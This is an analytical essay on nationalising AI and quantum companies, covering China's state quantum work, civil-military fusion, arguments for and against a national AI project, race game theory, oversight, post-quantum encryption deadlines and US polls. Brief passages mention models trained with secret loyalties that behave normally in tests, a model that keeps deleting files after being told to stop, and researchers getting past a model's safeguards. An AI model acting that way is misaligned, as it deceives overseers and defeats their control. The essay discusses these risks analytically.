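These transfers moved equipment from private to state ownership, but the public evidence fits a commercial exit much better than nationalisation. The transfers seem to have begun with the companies no longer wanting the equipment, rather than with a government decision to acquire it. Alibaba was reorganising its business and had just cancelled plans to list its cloud division separately. Both companies were spending heavily on AI, which was expected to bring in revenue much sooner than quantum computing. Neither announced a government order or a sale. Officials may have encouraged the donations in private, but there is no published evidence that they forced them.

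China Telecom's purchase of control over QuantumCTek is closer to a takeover. Scientists from the University of Science and Technology of China founded QuantumCTek in Hefei, and it makes equipment for quantum communication and computing. In 2024 a subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Telecom agreed to pay about 1.9 billion yuan for new shares that would make it the controlling shareholder. QuantumCTek negotiated the sale and received the money for its business, but control passed to the state.

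State institutions now do much of China's most advanced quantum work. In December 2024 China Telecom's quantum subsidiary, QuantumCTek and the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a computer with a 504-qubit chip. A few months later the university in Hefei published results from a 105-qubit processor, Zuchongzhi 3.0, on a calculation designed to be very hard for ordinary computers. The Five-Year Plan makes national laboratories the "pillar" of the research system and adds a large facility for precise quantum measurement. Some companies remain, including Origin Quantum, also in Hefei, but they depend heavily on public investors and customers.

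State laboratories can work on quantum computers for a decade without a profitable product, and the technology may need that long. Officials can also easily restrict what these laboratories publish or assign them military projects. The drawback is that fewer independent owners decide which designs to pursue, and two companies that could have found commercial uses for the machines have stopped looking.

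### Civil-military fusion

Civil-military fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. The new plan emphasises "intelligentised" warfare, including AI and autonomous systems, according to the defence publisher Janes, so the armed forces have good reason to want civilian AI.

American analysts disagree about how closely China's leading AI developers are involved with the military. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026) argues that the Communist Party "collapses the boundaries between state, military, and private sector" and treats AI as a tool of all three. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex, and points out that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China.

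Part of the disagreement comes from confusing military use of a model with cooperation by its developer. CNAS cites research on the use of DeepSeek in Chinese military and police systems. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an army can run its models without asking the company. In 2024, researchers linked to the Chinese military published work on a military chatbot they had built from Meta's Llama, another model with published weights, even though Meta's licence prohibited military use.

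There is some evidence of closer cooperation. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but published no evidence. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence companies and research institutes were leading suppliers, but most of the organisations that won at least two contracts were companies that reported no state ownership. Civilian companies do sell AI to the Chinese military, even if the developers of the most advanced models are not prominent among them.

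The Cairo Review's narrower claim is therefore plausible. On the public record, OpenAI and Anthropic have closer ties to their country's security agencies than DeepSeek or Moonshot AI have to China's. But that record is uneven, because American companies announce defence contracts and the Anthropic case put hundreds of details before two courts, while China publishes only some of its military purchases.

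Having few ties to the Chinese military now would also do little to protect a developer if the military asked for its help later. A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. Anthropic was able to refuse the Pentagon's terms in public and sue when the government punished it. A Chinese developer that tried the same would be much less likely to succeed, and would still need the regulator's approval for its next chatbot.

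### Control and talent

The Cairo Review warns that China could harm its developers by directing them too heavily. Good AI researchers want freedom to experiment, contact with colleagues abroad and a share in a successful company. If officials took those away, the best people might leave, and cheap state computing power would not make up for the loss. Sudden policy changes can do similar harm. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang notes in the DigiChina collection that China often lets a new industry grow and then intervenes sharply once problems appear, which can frighten investors and entrepreneurs.

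This argument is based on incentives, and so far the figures do not show a general flight of talent. The research group MacroPolo tracked researchers who published at a leading AI conference and found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution studied more than 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that over half had never studied or worked outside China. China can evidently train and keep enough researchers to stay close to the frontier under its present rules.

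These figures mostly predate the travel restrictions and the decision on Manus, so they can't show what those measures will do. Holding researchers' passports stops them from leaving, but it may also discourage Chinese researchers abroad from returning. The government seems aware of the problem. The Five-Year Plan promises better pay for researchers, easier movement between universities and companies, and a new immigration system for skilled foreigners.

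## Whether state control makes the technology safer

A government that took over the leading AI laboratories might guard their models better and stop the laboratories from racing one another. It would also own a technology that nobody else in the country could match. Supporters and opponents of nationalisation often agree that AI is dangerous, but disagree about whether careless companies or an unchecked state would be more dangerous.

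### The case for public control

Spencer Ackerman's *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) calls for seizing the AI companies without compensating their owners. Ackerman, a national security journalist, first made the argument in an October column for the news site Zeteo. He points out that a senior Anthropic researcher puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, yet still works there. Ackerman argues that people outside the laboratories can't tell whether the staff are "building an extinction machine or simply engaged in now-routine fraud", and that in either case a few rich executives should not be in charge. He calls whether the public or the companies' owners should rule "a sovereignty question".

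Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic supports. He says it would have regulators block a model only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define catastrophic risk. A threshold for emergency powers does not make smaller harms legal, but it is fair to ask why a company should help set it.

The Defense Production Act, which Ackerman wants to use, no longer lets the government requisition property, and the Constitution requires compensation. Congress could pass a new law and pay the owners without weakening his argument about safety. A harder problem is that a takeover would give the security agencies more control over AI unless Congress put a civilian body in charge, even though Ackerman objects to the companies' growing role in the security state.

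Senator Bernie Sanders proposes a partial takeover, in which a public fund would receive 50% of the stock in large AI companies. The government would have voting shares and equal representation on each board, so it could "block decisions that hurt our citizens", as he wrote in a New York Times article quoted in *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Officials could then veto a dangerous release, which the 1% or 2% stakes in quantum companies do not allow. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* agrees that the concentration of power among technology oligarchs is AI's most urgent risk, but rejects his remedy.

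Other supporters want a single national project. They argue that competing laboratories have a reason to skip tests, because the delay might let a rival get ahead, whereas a single project could stop when its staff found a problem. It would also give spies fewer targets. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in early 2026 that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build the most advanced AI, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

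### The case for private development

Adam Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute in June 2026, argues that any form of nationalisation would damage the process of discovering what works. Nobody knows in advance which designs will succeed, and a few years ago the public had not heard of some of today's leading AI companies. If the state owned a company, officials would have to decide which technical approaches to fund and which uses to allow, and companies would spend their effort on pleasing those officials.

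Thierer relies mainly on the economist Alfred Kahn, who wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to confuse the public interest with the interests of existing companies. President Jimmy Carter later put Kahn in charge of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled American airlines' routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that abolishing the board was the only solution.

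That example supports keeping officials out of business decisions, which is a narrower conclusion than Thierer's and is compatible with strict safety tests. Congress ended the board's control over routes and fares but kept the separate agency that enforces aviation safety, and flying became much safer over the following decades. Thierer himself accepts general regulation and broad taxes as alternatives to public ownership.

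Thierer's argument about speech is more directly relevant to safety. The Trump administration used its golden share in US Steel to keep a plant open, and he fears that officials with similar power over an AI company would influence its models' answers. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warns of a "Central Government AI" with power over information and human behaviour. Sacks also called Sanders' plan a "stupidity tax" (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, 2026).

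Much of the disagreement is about whether AI is developing too fast. Thierer treats slower innovation as a drawback of state ownership. Somebody who expects the next few models to be uncontrollable would see it as the main benefit, provided that foreign developers slow down too.

### One Western project or several

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines whether the United States and its allies should combine their efforts to build it. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is very uncertain, but its best guess is that combining them would do more harm than good.

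Merging the laboratories would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps less than expected. Teams inside the project could still compete for computing power and promotion, and regulation could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also has some safety benefits. Companies publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals, and they examine one another's products. In June 2026, for example, researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, found a way around Fable's safeguards.

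The effect on security is also mixed. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. But its models would be more valuable, so foreign spies would try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner. If the project grew larger than all the separate laboratories combined, it would also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to enter. Forethought therefore expects a merger to do more to prevent theft by criminals and terrorists than theft by China, which has the skill and would have an even stronger motive. The government could instead require several companies to meet the same high security standard, or protect them itself.

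Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compare a US national project with other ways the world might handle advanced AI:

| Approach | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies under light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries deter one another by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
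| An international halt to dangerous development | Low | Low | Low | Medium |

These ratings are judgements by researchers who favour a halt, so they are not independent evidence that a halt would work. The first two rows are still useful to compare. Barnett and Scher expect a national project to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, but they think it would increase the risks of war and tyranny. They rate the risk of losing control as high in both cases, because engineers would still not know how to control a superintelligent system after a change of owner.

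### Whether central control would speed up a race abroad

A project that reduces competition at home may alarm other governments. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) tests the case for a national race by accepting its supporters' assumption that artificial superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed country. If China believed that too, it would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the work was finished. If China could steal the models instead, the United States would gain little from winning. Good security would therefore reduce the risk of theft but increase the risk of an attack.

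Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each country prefers restraint if it expects the other to hold back too. In their illustrative scoring, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

Suppose the United States believes that China will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is more than 1/9, or about 11%, and inspections could easily provide that much confidence.

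The answer depends heavily on the score for winning alone. If it were 9 instead of 2, restraint would be better only if *p* were above 50%. If it were above 10, racing would be better whatever the other side did, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. So a president who expects victory to bring lasting safety will see a different game from one who expects war or an uncontrollable machine.

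In another of the paper's examples, a country thinks that if it builds superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it, and that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance its rival will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. A government concerned only with national survival would knowingly accept the 10% risk and build it. Changing that decision requires an agreement that makes the rival less likely to build superintelligence, and a secret national project makes such an agreement harder to reach.

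Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about checking compliance because they expect a superintelligence project to look very different from civilian AI. That is doubtful, because the strongest current models are commercial products, and the same data centres could train either a better office assistant or a system with military value.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If this is right, an American crash programme could start the race it was meant to win. The paper also notes that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side could underestimate the other and go to war expecting to win.

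Supporters of a merger can argue that pooling Western computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for safety work late in development. Forethought takes this possibility seriously, but notes that China might merge its own laboratories in response. Pausing a project created to beat China would also be politically difficult, even with a comfortable lead.

### An invented example of accident risk

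Suppose four companies are each trying to build a very advanced AI system, and each has a 3% chance of causing a disastrous accident. If the risks are independent, the chance that all four avoid an accident is 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, so the chance of at least one accident is 11.5%.

Replacing the four companies with one state project makes an accident less likely only if the project's risk is below 11.5%. The project could therefore be more than three times as dangerous as any one company and still reduce the total risk. Haste to beat a foreign rival, or secrecy that stopped outsiders from spotting mistakes, could push its risk above that threshold. Better staff and the freedom to stop for a few months could reduce the project's risk.

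The result also depends on whether the companies make the same mistakes. They hire from the same universities and train their models in similar ways, so an unnoticed flaw in a shared method might affect all of them at once. In the next table, each company's total risk stays at 3%, but the portion that comes from a shared flaw varies.

| Risk from a flaw that all four share | Chance of at least one accident | The single project is safer if its risk is below |
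|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 2% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| 3% | 3% | 3% |

If the entire risk is shared, closing three of the companies achieves nothing by itself.

The calculation assumes that every accident is equally bad. A project with four companies' computing power might have a worse accident, and no independent laboratory would be left to help contain it. If that accident would do twice as much damage, the project would be safer than the four companies only if its risk of an accident were below about 5.7%, even when the companies' risks are independent.

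Foreign projects can reverse the result. If one project abroad also has a 3% risk, the chance of at least one accident among the five is 14.1%. If the state project at home has a risk of only 5%, but creating it frightens the foreign government into rushing and raises the foreign risk to 10%, the total rises to 14.5%. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the example shows only that a merger can reduce the risk at home and still fail to make the world safer.

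### Who would check the state

State control might replace company secrets with classified ones. In 1947 a memorandum at the US Atomic Energy Commission ordered staff to withhold documents about experiments on people if publication might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits, which had little to do with protecting nuclear weapons secrets. An AI project could hide a failed safety test for similar reasons, and an employee who revealed it might face prison for disclosing classified information. The Trump administration's refusal to publish even its unclassified framework for reviewing models adds to this concern.

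A government is subject to checks that a company lacks, including elections, congressional committees, inspectors general and freedom-of-information law. These checks are slow, but they can work if legislators know what to ask and have staff with the right clearances. Advanced AI might weaken these checks in a way that ordinary secrets do not.

Katzke and Futerman argue that any AI system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over their own country. Today's presidents and generals need thousands of officials and soldiers to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. An AI system that did the same work might not refuse, which would make a coup easier.

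Forethought also warns that somebody could give a model secret loyalties by training it to behave normally in tests while serving one person's interests. Having several independent laboratories would mean more outside experts who might detect this and would want to expose it. A single project would have fewer rivals and a closer relationship with the president.

A state project could include some safeguards. Forethought suggests a central project that would only train and test the basic models, then share slightly weaker versions with companies that would adapt and sell them. Rules could also limit the project's lobbying, advertising and media investment. But all these rules would depend on the goodwill of a government that could change them, whereas a competing company shares its products because it needs customers.

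Private control of AI is also dangerous, as Ackerman and Bernie Sanders point out. One company might use its models to improve their successors so quickly that nobody could catch up. Forethought proposes external oversight and a duty to sell cheap access to nearly the best model. The leading company might also have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best. These measures would limit the company's monopoly without creating a state monopoly.

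### Harmless models and obedient models

"Safe AI" can mean a system that does not harm people or one that does what its owner orders. The two meanings overlap for most purposes. For example, a model that keeps deleting files after being told to stop is unsafe in both senses. But if the owner orders something harmful, a model that complies is safe only in the second sense.

Anthropic regarded its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons as safety measures, while the Pentagon treated them as a danger to its operations. China's official test for chatbots counts forbidden political content as a safety risk, alongside discrimination and violations of privacy. A government that nationalised a laboratory could therefore improve every score on its own safety test while making citizens less safe from the government.

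Rendall and colleagues expect leaders to demand AI that serves their own interests rather than humanity's. Companies also pursue their own interests, but they cannot lawfully jail a critic or send an army abroad. An obedient model is therefore more dangerous when a state controls it than when a company does.

Few people would want the opposite extreme, a military model that overruled an elected government whenever it judged a policy immoral, especially since developers do not fully understand how models make such judgements. A reasonable compromise is for models to always accept an authorised order to stop but refuse a short list of orders to act, such as orders to help overturn an election. Katzke and Futerman make a similar comparison with soldiers, who must obey their commanders but refuse illegal orders. A legislature has a better claim to write the list than a company or a general.

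### Oversight without ownership

Public oversight is meant to give society the benefits of control without giving one owner all the power. In one version Forethought discusses, several companies would keep developing AI, but each would need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. The government would also set security standards for model weights. Companies could still expose one another's mistakes, and officials could stop them all from rushing.

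Abiri argues that such rules need not slow useful innovation, because clear requirements can reduce uncertainty and companies may work faster when they know what is expected. However, much of the research he relies on concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. A three-month safety test will still delay a product by three months if the company can't do it alongside other work.

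Regulators can also become too close to the companies they oversee, which was Kahn's objection. American aviation regulators let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Oversight fails in this way when the company understands the product much better than the regulator does, which is common in AI.

Public ownership would not necessarily make an AI laboratory easier to oversee. Its staff would still understand its models better than the officials who checked them, and the government would have more to lose from an embarrassing finding. A separate regulator with its own experts, secure access to models and the power to stop a release would help whether the laboratory was public or private.

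A serious weakness of overseeing private developers is that approval rules might be too slow if a model became so dangerous that any competition was unacceptable. The government might then need to take control of particular data centres or models. This supports preparing limited emergency powers, with a time limit and a quick court hearing, much more strongly than it supports owning every laboratory in advance.

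### Replacing encryption before quantum computers can break it

The main public danger from quantum computers is that they could break current encryption. Once a bank adopts post-quantum cryptography, a quantum computer should be unable to read its new messages, whoever owns the machine. Nationalising every American quantum company would not protect the bank from a Chinese machine.

Officials have set the following dates for the change:

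| Authority | Main dates |
|---|---|
| US National Security Agency | From 1 January 2027, new equipment for national-security systems must support approved post-quantum methods, with some exceptions |
| US standards agency NIST, in a 2024 draft | Discourage weaker keys, such as 2,048-bit RSA, after 2030 and disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2035 |
| UK National Cyber Security Centre, in 2025 | Identify systems that need changing by 2028, upgrade the most important by 2031 and finish by 2035 |
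| EU governments, in a 2025 roadmap | Begin by the end of 2026, protect high-risk systems by the end of 2030 and finish most others by the end of 2035 |

These dates were cautious when officials chose them, but Google's 2026 estimate of the quantum computer needed to break elliptic-curve encryption makes 2035 look late for sensitive systems.

The cryptographer Michele Mosca's rule is that some of an organisation's information is at risk if the years needed to replace its encryption, plus the years the information must stay secret, exceed the years until a code-breaking computer exists. A hospital that finishes its upgrade in 2031 and must protect records for 15 years is exposed if the computer arrives before 2046, because a spy could have copied records under the old encryption as late as 2031.

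By October 2025, more than half of the web traffic from human users through Cloudflare, a large internet company, had post-quantum protection for its encryption keys. Most of those users did nothing themselves, because browser makers and Cloudflare updated their software. The switch to post-quantum digital signatures is further behind. A signature under one common post-quantum standard takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve signature, so engineers have to redesign some systems to make room. Factory controllers and satellites may be difficult or impossible to update.

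The new methods could also have undiscovered weaknesses. In 2022 researchers used an ordinary computer to break SIKE, a scheme that NIST had been considering as a standard. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one, so that an attacker must defeat both.

Governments are important to this work because they write standards, set deadlines and decide which products their agencies may buy. They can do all of this without owning quantum companies. Ownership might create a conflict of interest, because an intelligence service with a code-breaking computer would benefit if other countries kept using vulnerable encryption. Britain hid its success against Germany's Enigma machine for almost thirty years after the Second World War. The first state to break modern encryption would have a similar reason for secrecy, and its own citizens might be slower to protect themselves as a result.

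AI has no equivalent remedy. People can repair software flaws before an AI system finds them, but no single upgrade protects against everything a general-purpose model might do. The safety argument for controlling developers is therefore stronger for AI than for quantum computing.

### Public opinion

Many Americans like the idea of owning part of the AI industry. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), Verasight asked 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June whether they supported a proposed law to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public". The margin of error for the full sample was 2.8 percentage points.

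The pollsters told half of the respondents that "a Senator" had proposed the law, and 69% of those 849 people supported it. They told the other 841 that the senator was Bernie Sanders, and 64% supported it. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. The question had no "not sure" option and did not mention compensation, the effect on pension funds or government control of the companies. The result is good evidence that a public share of the profits sounds fair to people, but much weaker evidence about whether they want officials to run a laboratory.

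Safety rules were more popular than the stock transfer in the same survey:

| Proposal or opinion | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Require companies to publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support |
| Require independent experts to review those systems before release | 89% support |
| Let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk | 81% support |
| The government should generally have the final say in safety disputes with AI companies | 49% agree |
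| AI companies should generally have the final say | 15% agree |

The remaining respondents to the question about the final say, just over a third, were unsure. Support for the government was much lower when the question included an "unsure" option and mentioned that companies might disagree.

In a September poll of Democratic voters, far more supported "public ownership and operation" of AI than opposed it, according to People's Policy Project's *Popularist Public Ownership* (2026), whose author commissioned the poll and favours nationalisation. Large majorities in the same poll supported public ownership of healthcare and the electricity grid.

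Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a February survey, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans that the US government could regulate AI effectively. People who support public ownership may be imagining a government they trust, but whoever wins the next election would then control the companies.

Other surveys suggest growing suspicion of the industry. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* found that 52% of voters saw big technology companies as the greater threat to the country's future, up from 35% in 2019. The share choosing big government fell from 58% to 47%. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,320 US adults in June and July, found that 68% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial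 intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) put the share who held that view in October at 64%.
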